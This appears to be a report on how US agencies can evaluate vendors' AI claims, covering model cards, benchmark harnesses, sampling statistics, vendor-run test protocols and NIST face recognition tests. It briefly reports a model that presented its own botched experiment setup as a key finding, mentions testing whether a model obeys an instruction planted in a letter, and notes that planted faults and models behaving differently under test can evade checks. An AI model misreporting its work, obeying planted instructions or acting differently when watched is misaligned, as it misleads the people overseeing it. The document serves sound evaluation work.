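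The information available also depends on the vendor. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosures about data, computing power and other inputs. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or their mitigations. According to Hickok, xAI nevertheless has a federal contract at 42 cents per agency.

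Smaller developers' model cards have gaps as well. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing requirements. Only about 60% described uses for which the model was unsuitable, so a buyer could not learn from the remaining cards which tasks to avoid. About 20% covered interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings).

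A completed model card can also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got. Counts of completed fields, like most of those above, cannot reveal such a gap.

### Vendors judging their own products

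Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy has lobbied OMB for independent evaluation of AI vendors' claims, argues that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves. OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards, so a vendor can answer in generalities, and agencies may find it hard to compare offers. Vendors also choose which benchmarks to report. Many benchmarks come from the AI industry, and companies can tune their models to score well on them. Hickok says that M-25-22, an earlier OMB purchasing memo, requires independent evaluation of AI systems, but that M-26-04 mentions no such requirement for LLMs.

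xAI's documents support the complaint. The company released its Grok 4 model without a system card, Hickok writes. A later card acknowledged deception, political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but gave no meaningful detail on what xAI was doing about them. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias", even though bias is the subject of M-26-04. xAI could hand that card to an agency and, on this item, meet OMB's minimum.

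OMB says it asks vendors for limited information because a reseller can't pass on what the developer won't share, and because disclosing weights would expose sensitive technical data. It does not defend self-evaluation itself. OMB also presents M-26-04 as an addition to its earlier memos, M-25-21 and M-25-22, and says that following all three will keep humans accountable for decisions involving LLMs.

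The last point partly answers Hickok. An agency using an LLM for high-impact work must test it under M-25-21, whatever the vendor's documents contain. But many LLMs do routine work that the rule doesn't cover, such as drafting announcements. For these, the vendor's account may be the only evidence the agency collects. And since M-26-04 does not require independent tests of neutrality, the vendor could be the only party that has examined its model for the bias the memo is meant to prevent.

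Hickok is less persuasive on some details. Hickok objects that reports of bad outputs go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. That is true of the feedback channel vendors must provide, but OMB also told agencies to set up processes for their own users to report violations. Hickok also faults OMB for overlooking third-party components. Agencies may ask about controls a vendor has added to another developer's model, but that heading does not cover outside datasets or tools the developer used to build the model.

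More than 20 procurement officials whom Hickok interviewed all wanted robust, independent evaluations and said that risks should be identified before deployment. Independent tests cost money, so an agency can't commission one for every claim in a model card. To decide which claims to check, it needs to know how the vendor arrived at them.

### Why a score needs its test conditions

A benchmark score measures a model together with the software around it during the test, called the harness. Changing the harness can change the score greatly. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an AI system plays unfamiliar games and must work out the rules and goals without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another, called the Provider Adapter.

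In the standard harness, the model selects what to write in its notes and carries them forward as it plays. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. With the adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%.

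Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored even higher, at 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the model reached this score only with a provider adapter.

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to test how well a model performs with its provider's own tools. An agency choosing between two developers should compare scores from the standard harness. If it plans to use OpenAI's service with those tools switched on, the adapter's score is more relevant. An integrator's product might leave them out, giving the agency a weaker system than the headline score suggests. Neither score indicates how well the model reads benefit claims.

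Buyers often see only the headline figure. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score alone. Published figures can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found five changed figures. The hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. An agency should therefore save a dated copy of any document it relies on.

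### Grading a vendor's claim

OMB gave agencies no method for judging the documents they collect. A workable method is to answer five questions about each claim that would affect the agency's decision.

| Question | What the agency needs to know | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | The exact model and release, and whether the contract covers the same one | A result for one release may not hold for the next |
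| Who tested it? | The tester's name, who paid, and who decided what to publish | A developer can leave out poor results |
| On what data? | The source and number of cases, what counted as correct, and any overlap with training data | The cases may be easier than the agency's, or already familiar to the model |
| In what configuration? | The harness, system prompt, filters and effort setting, and whether the service runs a compressed copy of the model | The agency may receive a different set-up |
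| Can the agency repeat it? | The code, prompts and test cases, or enough detail to rebuild the test | Repeating a test is the best check on a reported result |

Some answers will be hard to get. In the 2025 index, six of the 13 companies had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions of their models, so a customer may struggle to tell which version a result applies to. Sometimes another agency has tested the same product and has no reason to exaggerate its score. Vought tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance.

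The agency can then give the claim one of three grades. A claim is *confirmed* if the agency, or a tester independent of the vendor and developer, has obtained a similar result with the version and configuration that the agency will use. It is *documented* if the vendor has explained how it ran the test but no one has confirmed the result in this way. It is *asserted* if the version, tester, data or configuration is unknown. Averaging the five answers would be misleading, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a careful independent test of last year's model does not confirm a claim about the current one.

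Suppose the vendor of the medical-file tool says its summaries are 96% accurate. When asked, it explains that the developer's staff tested the May release on 500 typed hospital discharge reports. A summary counted as accurate if it contained no false statements. The test did not include the privacy filter that the vendor has since added, and the agency will receive the October release. The developer will share its prompts but not the reports.

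The 96% accuracy claim is documented, and the details are more useful than the figure. A summary that left out a diagnosis would have counted as accurate, even though omitted evidence is the error most likely to cause a claimant to lose benefits. The developer also did not test scans of handwritten notes, which make up many of the agency's files. The agency now knows to start its own testing with omissions and handwriting, and to keep the privacy filter on.

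The agency can use the same questions to identify weak claims quickly. If the vendor had replied only that "internal testing" produced the figure, the claim would be graded "asserted", and the agency would treat the tool's accuracy as unmeasured until it ran its own tests. Some claims, such as a promise that the service deletes users' questions after 30 days, can never rise above that grade through queries. For these, the agency needs an audit or a contract term that makes the vendor liable if the promise is false.

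A grade applies only to the release and configuration the agency assessed. OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to an LLM already under contract. When the agency receives these disclosures, it should regrade the affected claims, starting with any it used to justify deployment.

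## Tests the agency runs by querying the system

An agency can test a model it cannot look inside by choosing the cases, deciding what counts as an error and checking every output. It needs little from the vendor except a working connection. Casper and colleagues doubt that queries alone can support a serious audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on queries and argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because testers can attribute what they observe to the system itself, while other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence. They concede that an auditor cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

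### Why published scores are not enough

Even an accurate benchmark score can mislead a buyer whose work differs from the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

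In an earlier round in October, the previous versions of the two models had instead tied, with work that met 65% of Epoch's grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Some bad failures don't show in that score. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

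An agency cannot tell from Epoch's results which model to buy. The October round had only 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*, and research work has little in common with processing forms. Rankings also differ between task sets. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They deliberately left out government work to cover the fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the most impact. To learn how a model handles its files, an agency will usually have to run its own tests.

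### What NIST has published on benchmark testing

NIST has begun to add the practical detail that the AI RMF lacks. On January 30, 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on tests in which software grades responses to a fixed set of items. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until March 31. It wrote the draft for technical staff at organizations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and suggests that such tests may be especially useful where time, expertise or money is short.

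NIST AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for building a customized assessment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents this method as a response to the AI RMF's call for testing and evaluation. Comments on the draft closed on October 6. An agency that builds a test from its own files may find AI 200-2 more suitable than AI 800-2, which is written for testers who select an existing benchmark.

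*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) gives more detail on running a test. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance builds on AI 800-2, which it still cited as a draft, and is for outside evaluators, whose position resembles a buyer's.

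All of this guidance is voluntary, and an agency that follows it closely can still choose a test too small to support its decision. The arithmetic below is meant to prevent that.

### Defining the task and the unacceptable errors

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives a million documents a year in support of claims and wants to use a hosted model to sort them. The model would send each document to one of 12 work queues, such as medical evidence, pay records or appeals. The agency treats this use as high-impact because a person can lose their benefits if their appeal is misplaced.

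The agency starts by writing down which errors it cares about. If the model files a bank statement with the pay records, a clerk moves it and the claimant never notices, but if it files an appeal as general correspondence, nobody may read the appeal before the deadline. A single accuracy figure would count these errors equally. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from a group of its researchers, recommends that testers report the severity of failures and the worst outcomes alongside the average. The example agency therefore defines a "serious error" as one that could make a claimant miss a deadline or lose evidence, and counts these errors separately.

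The agency's dated record of risk tolerance should include the whole test plan and the number of serious errors the agency can accept. Researchers call this kind of advance record preregistration. The International Network describes a strict version, in which testers get approval for both their experiments and a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model.

The plan should also state what the agency will assume if the evidence is inconclusive. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare it to a legal proceeding, in which one side has a presumption in its favor and the other bears the burden of proof. If the agency presumes that the system is acceptable, a small test favors the vendor, because a few queries will rarely find enough errors to overturn the presumption. If the agency presumes that serious errors exceed its tolerance, a small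 test leaves the question open and the agency does not use the system. This more cautious presumption suits a high-impact system whose internals the agency cannot inspect, but M-25-21 does not require it.

### Drawing and labeling real cases

The test documents should be a random sample of the documents the system will receive. In the example, a computer draws them from everything that arrived over the past year, so that seasonal forms, faint scans and handwritten letters appear about as often as they do in the mailroom. Staff shouldn't pick the cases, even to make the test hard, because they may misjudge which documents are difficult for the system. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports that, for a graduate-level science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the questions' estimated difficulty for 22 language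 models.

Unpublished files also lower the risk of contamination, since the developer is less likely to have trained on them than on a public benchmark.

Each document then needs a correct label. Two experienced examiners can label it independently, without seeing the model's choice, and a third can settle disagreements. The agency's old routing records would cost nothing to use, but they contain the clerks' mistakes. If 2% of those labels are wrong, a perfect system will appear to make about six errors on a sample of 300 documents.

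Staff should therefore reread every document on which the model and the label disagree. They should also reread a random sample of those on which the two agree, because both can be wrong. Errors in the answer key can distort other scores besides accuracy. The Princeton University researchers found that grading errors in a well-known customer service benchmark made systems look overconfident when they were right. Nearly every system's score for predicting its own failures improved once the researchers used only verified tasks.

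When the agency adjusts its instructions to the model, it should use documents other than those in the final evaluation. According to the International Network, using the same data to adjust the settings and report the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its guidance suggests three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The percentages are a rule of thumb. An agency should base the size of the final set on the number of errors it can tolerate, and can use the rest for tuning.

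### Fixing the configuration and repeating runs

The agency should test the product it will use, through the vendor's own service and with the vendor's filters switched on. Before the final run, it should record the model version, the provider, the system prompt, the effort setting and the date, then change nothing until the run ends. It should keep every input and output as well as the totals.

The provider belongs on that list because companies can serve the same model in different ways. To save money, one may run a compressed copy or lower the maximum document length. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. An agency could do this by sending a few dozen questions from a public benchmark through the vendor's service. The score would be weak evidence of how well the system handles benefit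 claims, but if it were far below the developer's figure, the agency would have a reason to ask what the vendor was running.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Many services have a "temperature" setting that controls this randomness, but some variation remains even at zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models. They argue that repeating tests should be a basic requirement, whereas the NIST draft treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

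Repeating each test matters because two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One might misfile the same 8% of documents every time, perhaps all from one hospital whose forms have an unusual layout, and the agency can send that hospital's mail to a clerk instead. That solution won't work for a system that misfiles a different 8% on each run, because the agency can't predict which documents will be misfiled.

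How the agency combines the runs can greatly change the result. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of getting a certain document right on each run, independent of the other runs.

| How the tester scores five runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the runs | 0.7 | 70% |
| Right at least once | 1 − 0.3⁵ | 99.8% |
| Right every time | 0.7⁵ | 17% |

A developer can fairly report the middle row if it wants to know what a model is capable of. The agency will process each document once, so it needs the average. It should ask which method produced any score in a vendor's documents.

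Running the same documents more times does not replace testing more documents. If the example agency ran 300 documents five times each, it would collect 1,500 answers but not 1,500 independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians estimate the effective number as *nm* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of documents, *m* is the number of runs per document and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs on the same document. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,500 answers count as 1,500 ÷ 3, or 500, independent answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same document, ρ is 1 and they count as only 300.

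### Scoring and reporting uncertainty

A sorting tool is easy to score because software can compare the queue the model chose with the correct one. Written output, such as a summary, needs a judge. Testers increasingly use another language model for this, with a detailed marking scheme. The International Network says they should check that model's grades against human grades on a representative sample. This check matters because, according to Hong, models in Epoch's November tests rated their own output above better human work.

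Suppose the model in the example sorts 276 of the 300 documents correctly, or 92%. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 300), about 1.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 89% to 95%. This interval is for what NIST calls "generalized accuracy", the accuracy on the wider population of similar items. "Benchmark accuracy" covers only the items in the test, so its interval can be narrower. The agency has already dealt with the 300 documents and wants to know about the next million, so it should report generalized accuracy. NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate statistical model that can narrow the interval but requires more assumptions, and a small agency can do without it.

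The 24 mistakes were all minor. With no serious errors in 300 documents, the agency might be inclined to report a serious-error rate of zero, but a system that makes serious errors can easily get through 300 documents without one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

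One percent of a million documents is 10,000, so a perfect score on 300 random documents is compatible with up to about 10,000 serious errors a year. There may be far fewer, but the test cannot establish that. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. It puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3 ÷ *n* when there are no errors in *n* cases.

The agency can turn the calculation around and start from the number of errors it can accept.

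| Serious errors tolerated per year, in a million documents | Rate | Random documents needed, with no serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A test that allows no errors can also reject good systems. Suppose the agency tolerates 1,000 serious errors a year and the model would make only 200, a rate of 0.02%. Its chance of processing 3,000 documents without a serious error is 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%, so the agency would reject it almost half the time. To be fairer to the vendor, the agency could plan a larger test that permits a few errors. If the test allows one serious error, the agency needs about 4,750 documents instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. It has to choose that plan in advance, because adding documents after a bad result until the numbers improve invalidates the stated confidence level.

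These calculations assume that next year's documents will resemble last year's. A new form or a change in the law can make that assumption false, however large the sample.

### Comparing error rates between groups

A system can meet the agency's overall tolerance while treating some claimants much worse than others. Suppose the model in the example sorts 90% of documents correctly for one group of claimants and 85% for another. The agency doesn't know this and wants a test that would probably reveal it.

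Two choices determine the sample size. The agency accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, which gives the number 1.96 in the formula. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it is real, which gives 0.84. The number of cases needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)²

= 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680.

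The original 300 documents are far too few. With 150 in each group, the test would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. An agency that ran it and reported "no significant difference between groups" would be describing the result accurately but misleading its readers.

Small groups make this harder. If a group accounts for 5% of claims, a random draw would need about 13,600 documents to include 680 from that group. The agency needs fewer documents if it samples each group separately and then weights the results by the groups' real shares to calculate overall accuracy. It should also limit the number of comparisons or adjust for them. With ten independent comparisons, each carrying a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

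A five-point gap in accuracy between groups does not necessarily mean a gap in serious errors, which matter more to claimants. Serious errors are so rare that comparing their rates between groups takes much larger samples than comparing accuracy does. An agency that can't obtain those samples should record the risk as unmeasured.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Another test needs fewer documents. The agency takes a real letter, makes a copy that differs in only one attribute, such as the claimant's name, and submits both. If the model sends them to different queues, the changed attribute may be the cause. The agency doesn't need to know the correct queue for either letter, because it only checks whether the two outputs match.

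Suppose staff prepare 400 pairs, each with a name common in group A on one version and a name common in group B on the other. In 388 pairs, the model gives both versions the same result. In 11 of the other 12, only the group B version goes to the wrong queue, and in one, only the group A version does. If names made no difference, each of the 12 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would then be 2 × (1 + 12) ÷ 2¹², or about 0.6%, so the result is strong evidence that the name matters.

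Since outputs can vary between runs, the agency should also submit some unchanged documents twice. If identical copies go to different queues 3% of the time, then 12 mismatches in 400 pairs is the number expected by chance, and the only sign of a problem is that the mismatches mostly go in one direction. The edited versions must also be plausible, so a name changed on the first page must be changed in the signature too.

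Paired tests can miss unfairness that comes from the documents themselves. Claimants in one group may send more handwritten letters, or use a clinic with an old fax machine. A model that treats every name alike but does badly with faxes would pass a test that changes only the names. Comparing error rates between groups would detect the problem. An agency that cares about fairness needs both tests, and should be suspicious of a vendor that offers only paired tests.

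### Stress inputs and red-teaming

Random documents mostly test how the system handles ordinary conditions, so the agency has to create inputs to test unusual ones. In the example, staff could submit upside-down scans, blank pages, two letters scanned as one file, a document in Spanish and a form that belongs in none of the 12 queues. They could also submit a letter containing an instruction to the model, such as to mark the claim as urgent, and check whether the model follows it.

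Small changes deserve as much attention as dramatic ones. The Princeton University researchers found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often coped well with real technical failures such as timeouts but went wrong when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. They tested models from early 2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, the agency can check for this problem with little effort by rewriting its sorting instructions in three or four ways and rerunning the tuning set.

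For many stress inputs, the right response is to pass the document to a person. If the product gives a confidence score or an "unsure" option, the agency should test it by comparing error rates on the documents the model marks as sure and unsure. Most of the agents in the Princeton study couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong, and an agency couldn't rely on a system like that to flag its own mistakes.

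Stress test results belong in a separate part of the report from the accuracy score. If staff create 50 difficult documents and the model misfiles 20, the 40% error rate depends on how difficult staff made the documents. The agency learns which conditions cause errors and can then count how often those conditions occur in its mail.

Red-teamers testing the sorting tool might look for a way to make a claim jump the line or to obtain another claimant's details. They follow up whatever looks promising, so they are much better than random sampling at finding faults that an attacker could exploit. For the same reason, their results don't measure how often the tool fails. One success proves that a weakness exists, but 40 hours without a success shows only that these testers, with their skills, did not find one in that time. The report should therefore give the testers' experience, the hours they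 spent and the approaches they tried.

### Faults too rare for a random sample

Some faults appear only with an unusual input. Suppose the model in the example sends a document to the wrong queue whenever it contains a certain outdated form number, which happens in one document in 100,000. The agency would meet the fault about ten times a year. Its chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 random queries is:

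1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02, or about 2%.

A test of 2,000 random documents would have a 98% chance of missing an error that occurs about once in 100,000 documents. For a 95% chance of seeing the error even once, the agency would need to test about 300,000 random documents, nearly a third of a year's mail, and then notice one wrong result among them.

Testers are much more likely to find a fault if they already suspect what triggers it. Someone who suspects that old form numbers cause trouble can test the idea with a single query. Agencies should therefore collect suspicions before they test, from clerks who know the unusual cases, other agencies that use the product, and the vendor's list of known problems. This works for accidental faults but less well for planted ones, whose triggers testers are unlikely to guess. A model may also behave differently when the input suggests a test.

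How much a rare fault matters depends on the harm it could cause. Ten misfiled letters a year may be tolerable if claimants can reopen their cases. If the same fault could release someone's medical records, the agency shouldn't rely on random queries to rule it out.

### Practical obstacles

*License terms.* Some vendors' terms restrict benchmarking, limit automated queries or forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which red-teaming requires. A tester who ignores the terms could lose access mid-test. The agency should read the terms before designing its tests and get written permission for anything they forbid, ideally as a right to test in the contract. If the vendor refuses, the agency can still run ordinary documents through the service, since it is paying for that use, and should list the tests it could not perform.

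Queries are cheap, even with an expensive model. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text. If a document and its instructions take 3,000 tokens and the answer takes 200, one query costs 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 cents. Running 300 documents five times each would cost $48, and 300,000 queries would cost $9,600. Longer documents and more reasoning would raise these figures.

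Labeling the documents takes far more work than querying the system. If two examiners each spend five minutes on a document, 300 documents take 50 hours. At the same pace, 300,000 would take 50,000 hours, about a year's work for 25 people. For large samples, the agency can compare the model's choices with old routing records and have staff read only the documents where the two differ. If they differ on 4% of 30,000 documents, staff read 1,200. This finds many errors in a fraction of the time, but it misses errors that the clerk and the model both made, so the count is a minimum.

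Realistic test cases contain real people's medical and financial details, and sending them to a hosted service discloses those details. Redaction reduces the disclosure, but it also makes the documents unlike those the system will receive. Invented documents are safe and work well for stress and paired tests, but the agency cannot use them to estimate the error rate in real mail.

A better solution is to run the test in an environment the agency has already approved for such data. The General Services Administration (GSA) has a government-wide platform, USAi, where agencies can test AI tools securely, according to GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). An agreement between GSA and NIST's AI center is meant to support evaluation on USAi during procurement. If the agency has to use the vendor's own service, the contract should cover test files as well as live ones. In M-25-21,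 Vought says contract terms should keep vendors from using government data to train or improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission. He also points out that test data may count as a "data asset", which an agency may have to list in its data inventory.

Many agencies don't record race, disability or first language, so they cannot sort test cases by these traits. They can ask a sample of claimants to volunteer the information, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't. They can match records with another program that holds the data, if the law allows it. They can also estimate group membership from surnames and neighborhoods, which is quick but often wrong about individuals.

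Wrong group labels make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose that 10% of the people in each estimated group belong to the other one, and that these errors are unrelated to how well the model sorts. A group with a true accuracy of 90% will then appear to have 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 85 = 89.5%, and one with 85% will appear to have 85.5%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, so the agency needs about 1,070 cases per group to detect it instead of 680. If even estimates are unavailable, the agency can still run paired tests, because staff choose the attribute that differs and don't need to know anything about the original claimant.

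## Tests run by the vendor or by an independent laboratory

An agency sometimes has to evaluate a product before gaining access to query it. While vendors are competing for a contract, the agency may have no account on their systems, and some products run only on the vendor's machines until someone installs them. In these cases, the agency can use M-25-21's other example of an alternative test, "providing evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining results."

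Read literally, the phrase allows vendors to grade their own systems. OMB doesn't say who should hold the correct answers or calculate the score. An agency could send out 3,000 labeled documents, receive a slide reporting "97% accurate" and have done what the memo suggests. The vendor could get that figure without lying, by leaving out scans it considered unreadable or by running the set several times and reporting the best run. A vendor-run test is much more useful if the agency controls every part of it except the machine.

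### A protocol for vendor-run tests

Suppose the benefits agency that wants to sort its mail has four bidders. It could test them all on the same morning as follows.

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Each bidder states the version, settings and filters it is offering before it sees any documents. | Building a special version for the test |
| The agency sends the documents in random order, without labels or old routing codes. | Tuning the system to the answers |
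| Bidders return all outputs within two hours. | Having staff correct the outputs, or retraining on the documents |
| Bidders return a result for every document, including failures. | Dropping the hard cases |
| The agency scores the outputs and tells each bidder only its total. | Generous marking, and learning the labels from the results |
| The agency never uses the same documents for another scored test. | Preparing the next version for questions it has already met |

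The deadline works because people read slowly. At five minutes a document, 3,000 documents take 250 hours, so a bidder would need 125 people to read them all in two hours. But a bidder could run a better model than the one it is selling. To check for this, the agency can put a few hundred of the same documents through the winner's live service after the award. If the system normally gives identical documents the same result 97% of the time, but only 90% of the new results match those from the test, the winner should explain the difference.

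Missing results can inflate a score too. If a bidder returns results for 2,940 of the 3,000 documents and gets 2,852 right, its score is 97% of the documents it returned but only 95% of those it received. Agency staff will have to sort the other 60, so the lower figure is the better measure of the product's value.

Bidders should get one attempt each, because a bidder can exploit repeated scoring without ever seeing a label. A bidder might submit 20 versions of its system to a 300-document test, all with a true accuracy of 92% and unrelated errors. Each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the best of the 20 would on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high. The bidder could therefore expect a top score of about 95% without having improved anything. With 3,000 documents, the gain would shrink to about one point.

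The protocol doesn't protect the claimants. Three of the four bidders will lose, and each will have received 3,000 people's letters. The agency can require them to delete the files but can't easily check that they did.

### Contamination

Retiring used documents helps protect against contamination, in which test cases end up in a model's training data. OMB advises against training on test data and recommends assessing products for "overfitting to known test data," because a model trained on such data may learn spurious correlations that make it look accurate in tests but perform worse in real use. For example, a sorting model might learn to label letters from one clinic as appeals because that clinic's letters in the test set happened to be appeals.

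How far contamination inflates a score depends on how many cases leaked and how well the model learned them. If *a* is the model's accuracy on new cases, *c* is the share of the test that leaked and *m* is its accuracy on the leaked cases, then:

observed score = (1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × *m*

A model that is 80% accurate on new cases and has perfectly memorized a quarter of the test scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = 85%, which is higher than the score of an uncontaminated model that is 84% accurate. If it had memorized half the test, it would score 90%. Buyers rarely know *c* or *m*, so they can't correct a published score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

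An agency can use its own documents to measure how much a product overfits to the documents its vendor has seen. It splits 600 documents at random into two halves, gives the vendor one half with labels for setting up the product, and withholds the other. Once the product is ready, the agency tests it on both halves. Suppose it scores 97% on the vendor's half and 92% on the withheld half. Because the split was random, the withheld half is unlikely to be much harder. The five-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 8.6 points, so the product has probably overfitted, and the agency should rely on the 92% score.

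The same comparison is harder with a public benchmark. Staff can write new questions in the style of the old ones, but the model may do worse on them only because they are harder.

Storing files on an agency's own servers does not guarantee that they have stayed out of a model's training data. Blank forms and published appeal decisions are public, and an earlier contractor may have kept copies of the other files. Staff may also have pasted documents into a chatbot whose terms allow training on what users enter. Test documents should come from files that have not been exposed in any of these ways, which usually means recent ones.

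### Bringing the software to the data

In NIST's face recognition evaluations, developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers never see. This avoids the problem of handing out files. Some tests are one-to-one, comparing two photos as a passport gate does. Others are one-to-many, searching for a face in a gallery that may hold millions. OMB presumes that biometric identification is high-impact when police use it or when anyone uses it to identify people in public places. Many federal buyers of this software must therefore test it.

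Taking part is free. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, developers sign an agreement, fit their software to an interface that NIST publishes, run it through a validation package and send it in encrypted form. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe the test's safeguards in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. NIST first confirms that the software gives the same outputs on its computers as on the developer's. It supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it processes or contact a server. If NIST detects an attempt to contact a server, it stops all of the submitting organization's tests and deletes the reports. NIST lets developers submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test.

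NIST doesn't see the source code or the training data, so it knows little more about the software's internals than an ordinary buyer does. But it controls the machine the software runs on and has a large set of labeled photos. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports that the main dataset for NIST's 2018 one-to-many test held 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people.

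Developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In a 2026 update, a new algorithm from Iris ID had its best result in comparing pairs of border photos, where it ranked 112th. When set to accept one pair of strangers in a million, it failed to match 1.08% of pairs that showed the same person. If an airport's photos were like NIST's, about 1,080 of every 100,000 honest travelers would have to see an officer.

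That result wouldn't carry over to a police search. If software with the same one-in-a-million error rate compared a suspect's photo with each of 12 million strangers, it would produce about 12 false matches. A buyer therefore needs the result for its own kind of search. It also needs results for the people it serves, because error rates differ between population groups. NIST reports the rates by group, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences persist.

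Rankings matter less. The gaps between leading products are narrowing, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, so a product in fifth place may serve an agency as well as the winner. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in searches of a gallery of 12 million people and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company gave no error rate, so a buyer would have to look up the current one. It also told customers that its fairness result lets them be confident they "comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world." NIST had measured false positives, which does not establish legal compliance.

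NIST tests named versions, so an agency should ask which submitted version matches the product on offer. The agency should also try the product with its own cameras and lighting.

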